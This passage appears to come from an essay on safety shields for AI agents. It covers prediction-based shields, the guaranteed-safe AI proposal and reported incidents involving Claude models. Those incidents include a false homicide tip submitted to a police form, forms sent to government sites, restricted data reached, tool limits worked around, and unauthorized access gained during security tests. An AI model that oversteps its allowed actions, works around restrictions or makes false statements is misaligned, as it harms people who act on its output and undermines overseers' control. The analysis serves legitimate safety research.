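Mandatory checks made all four models safer in the workflows, but only one did better in the household tasks. They also increased the text the models had to process about sixfold in the workflows and threefold in the household tasks. Optional predictions were less useful. The agents asked for one in at most 47% of the workflows and 16% of the household tasks, and two of the four were less safe in the workflows than they were without predictions.

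When compared with recorded runs, some models' predictions had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but detects none of the risky ones. Several models detected a much smaller share of risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions given to the Qwen agent in the workflows. When irrelevant text replaced the real explanation, the agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When the predictions were inverted, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. The content of the predictions mattered mainly for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score alone is poor evidence that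 a shield predicts well.

A further test replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment, much as the Atari shield did with its emulator. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. The copy shows the effect of one action accurately, but the agent can still make a mistake later.

### The guaranteed-safe proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a much stricter standard. They want an AI system to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

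- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment.
- A safety specification states the property that the system should satisfy.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

These closely resemble a shield's safety model, its safety predicate and the algorithm that solves the safety game. The world model can also be a set of models or a probability distribution over them, which allows for uncertainty about which model is right.

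One objection is that nobody can build an adequate model of the open world. The proposal calls for a model that includes every potential future effect relevant to the specification. An agent on the internet can affect people, companies and other software, and the consequences of a single email depend on who reads it. The proof doesn't cover a consequence that the model leaves out, and a transition missing from a shield's model causes the same problem.

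Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model need not be "complete". How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. The water tank's shield, for example, did not need a model of the heater. Where the model can't describe the possible effects exactly, it can overestimate them.

How well this reply works depends on the specification. To prove that an agent never changes files outside one folder, a designer needs a model of the operating system's permissions but not of the people who use the files. A specification such as "the agent never misleads anyone into a harmful decision" is about people, so its model must include them. Overestimating the possible effects doesn't help much either, because if any message might mislead someone, the agent can't safely send any. The proposal is therefore more convincing for narrow tasks with clear boundaries than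 for a general assistant on the web.

Research since then has improved some of the components. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that a program can formally analyze. It points to existing methods for measuring the error of a learned abstraction, but proposes a research program rather than a finished system. Web simulators have also grown. *SeerGuard* describes WebWorld, a simulator trained on more than a million interactions. More training data may make such a simulator more accurate, but a verifier needs a bound on the remaining error.

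The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. Errors can also enter through the observations, the system's memory, the evaluation of a predicted outcome or the execution of the chosen action. None of this work yet guarantees the safety of an agent on the open web.

### What a predicate would have had to know

Such a guarantee would have to cover the kinds of actions seen in several incidents on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data, ran commands on outside servers or got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

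In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description, although the site contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions."

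A shield that enforced exactly these instructions would probably have approved the tip, because a false tip destroys no data. Several other predicates could have stopped it:

- **"Submit no forms."** A simple rule could enforce this without any prediction. It would also block search boxes and many of the harmless tasks that the test was meant to produce.
- **"Send nothing to the police."** The shield would have to recognize who runs the website, which was possible here from the page. The designer would also have to think of the police in advance, along with hospitals, courts and everyone else who might act on a false report.
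- **"Make no false statements to people who may act on them."** This comes closest to the actual problem, but the shield would have to know who reads the form and whether the statement is true. The second part is easier than it looks. A language model has never stood on a street in Philadelphia, so any eyewitness account it gives of its own is false.

Running the action in a copy of the website would have helped little. The copy could show that the form accepts the text, but not how detectives would respond to it. The real outcome also depended on how the website handled the tip after submission, which the model couldn't see. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the July 18 tip only when Anthropic contacted them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

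Other cases would have required different information. In one, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. A shield would have needed only information about where the task ended and which click would submit the form. For data behind a fee or an access token, it would have needed information about who was entitled to the data, because a server can return data to someone who isn't entitled to it.

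Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that when the model can't complete its task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence makes gaps in a list of rules more serious, because the agent may try one action after another until something gets through, whereas a random disturbance such as a gust of wind would hit a gap only by chance. A shield computed from a correct safety game doesn't have this weakness, because its proof covers every sequence of actions the agent might try.

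Even a good predicate fails if the shield is wrong about the current state. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A shield that relied on the same description would have treated real computers as simulated. A separate program could easily have checked for internet access before the agent started.

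After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behavior. Like a worst-case shield, this blocks many harmless actions, but nobody has to predict who will read a form.
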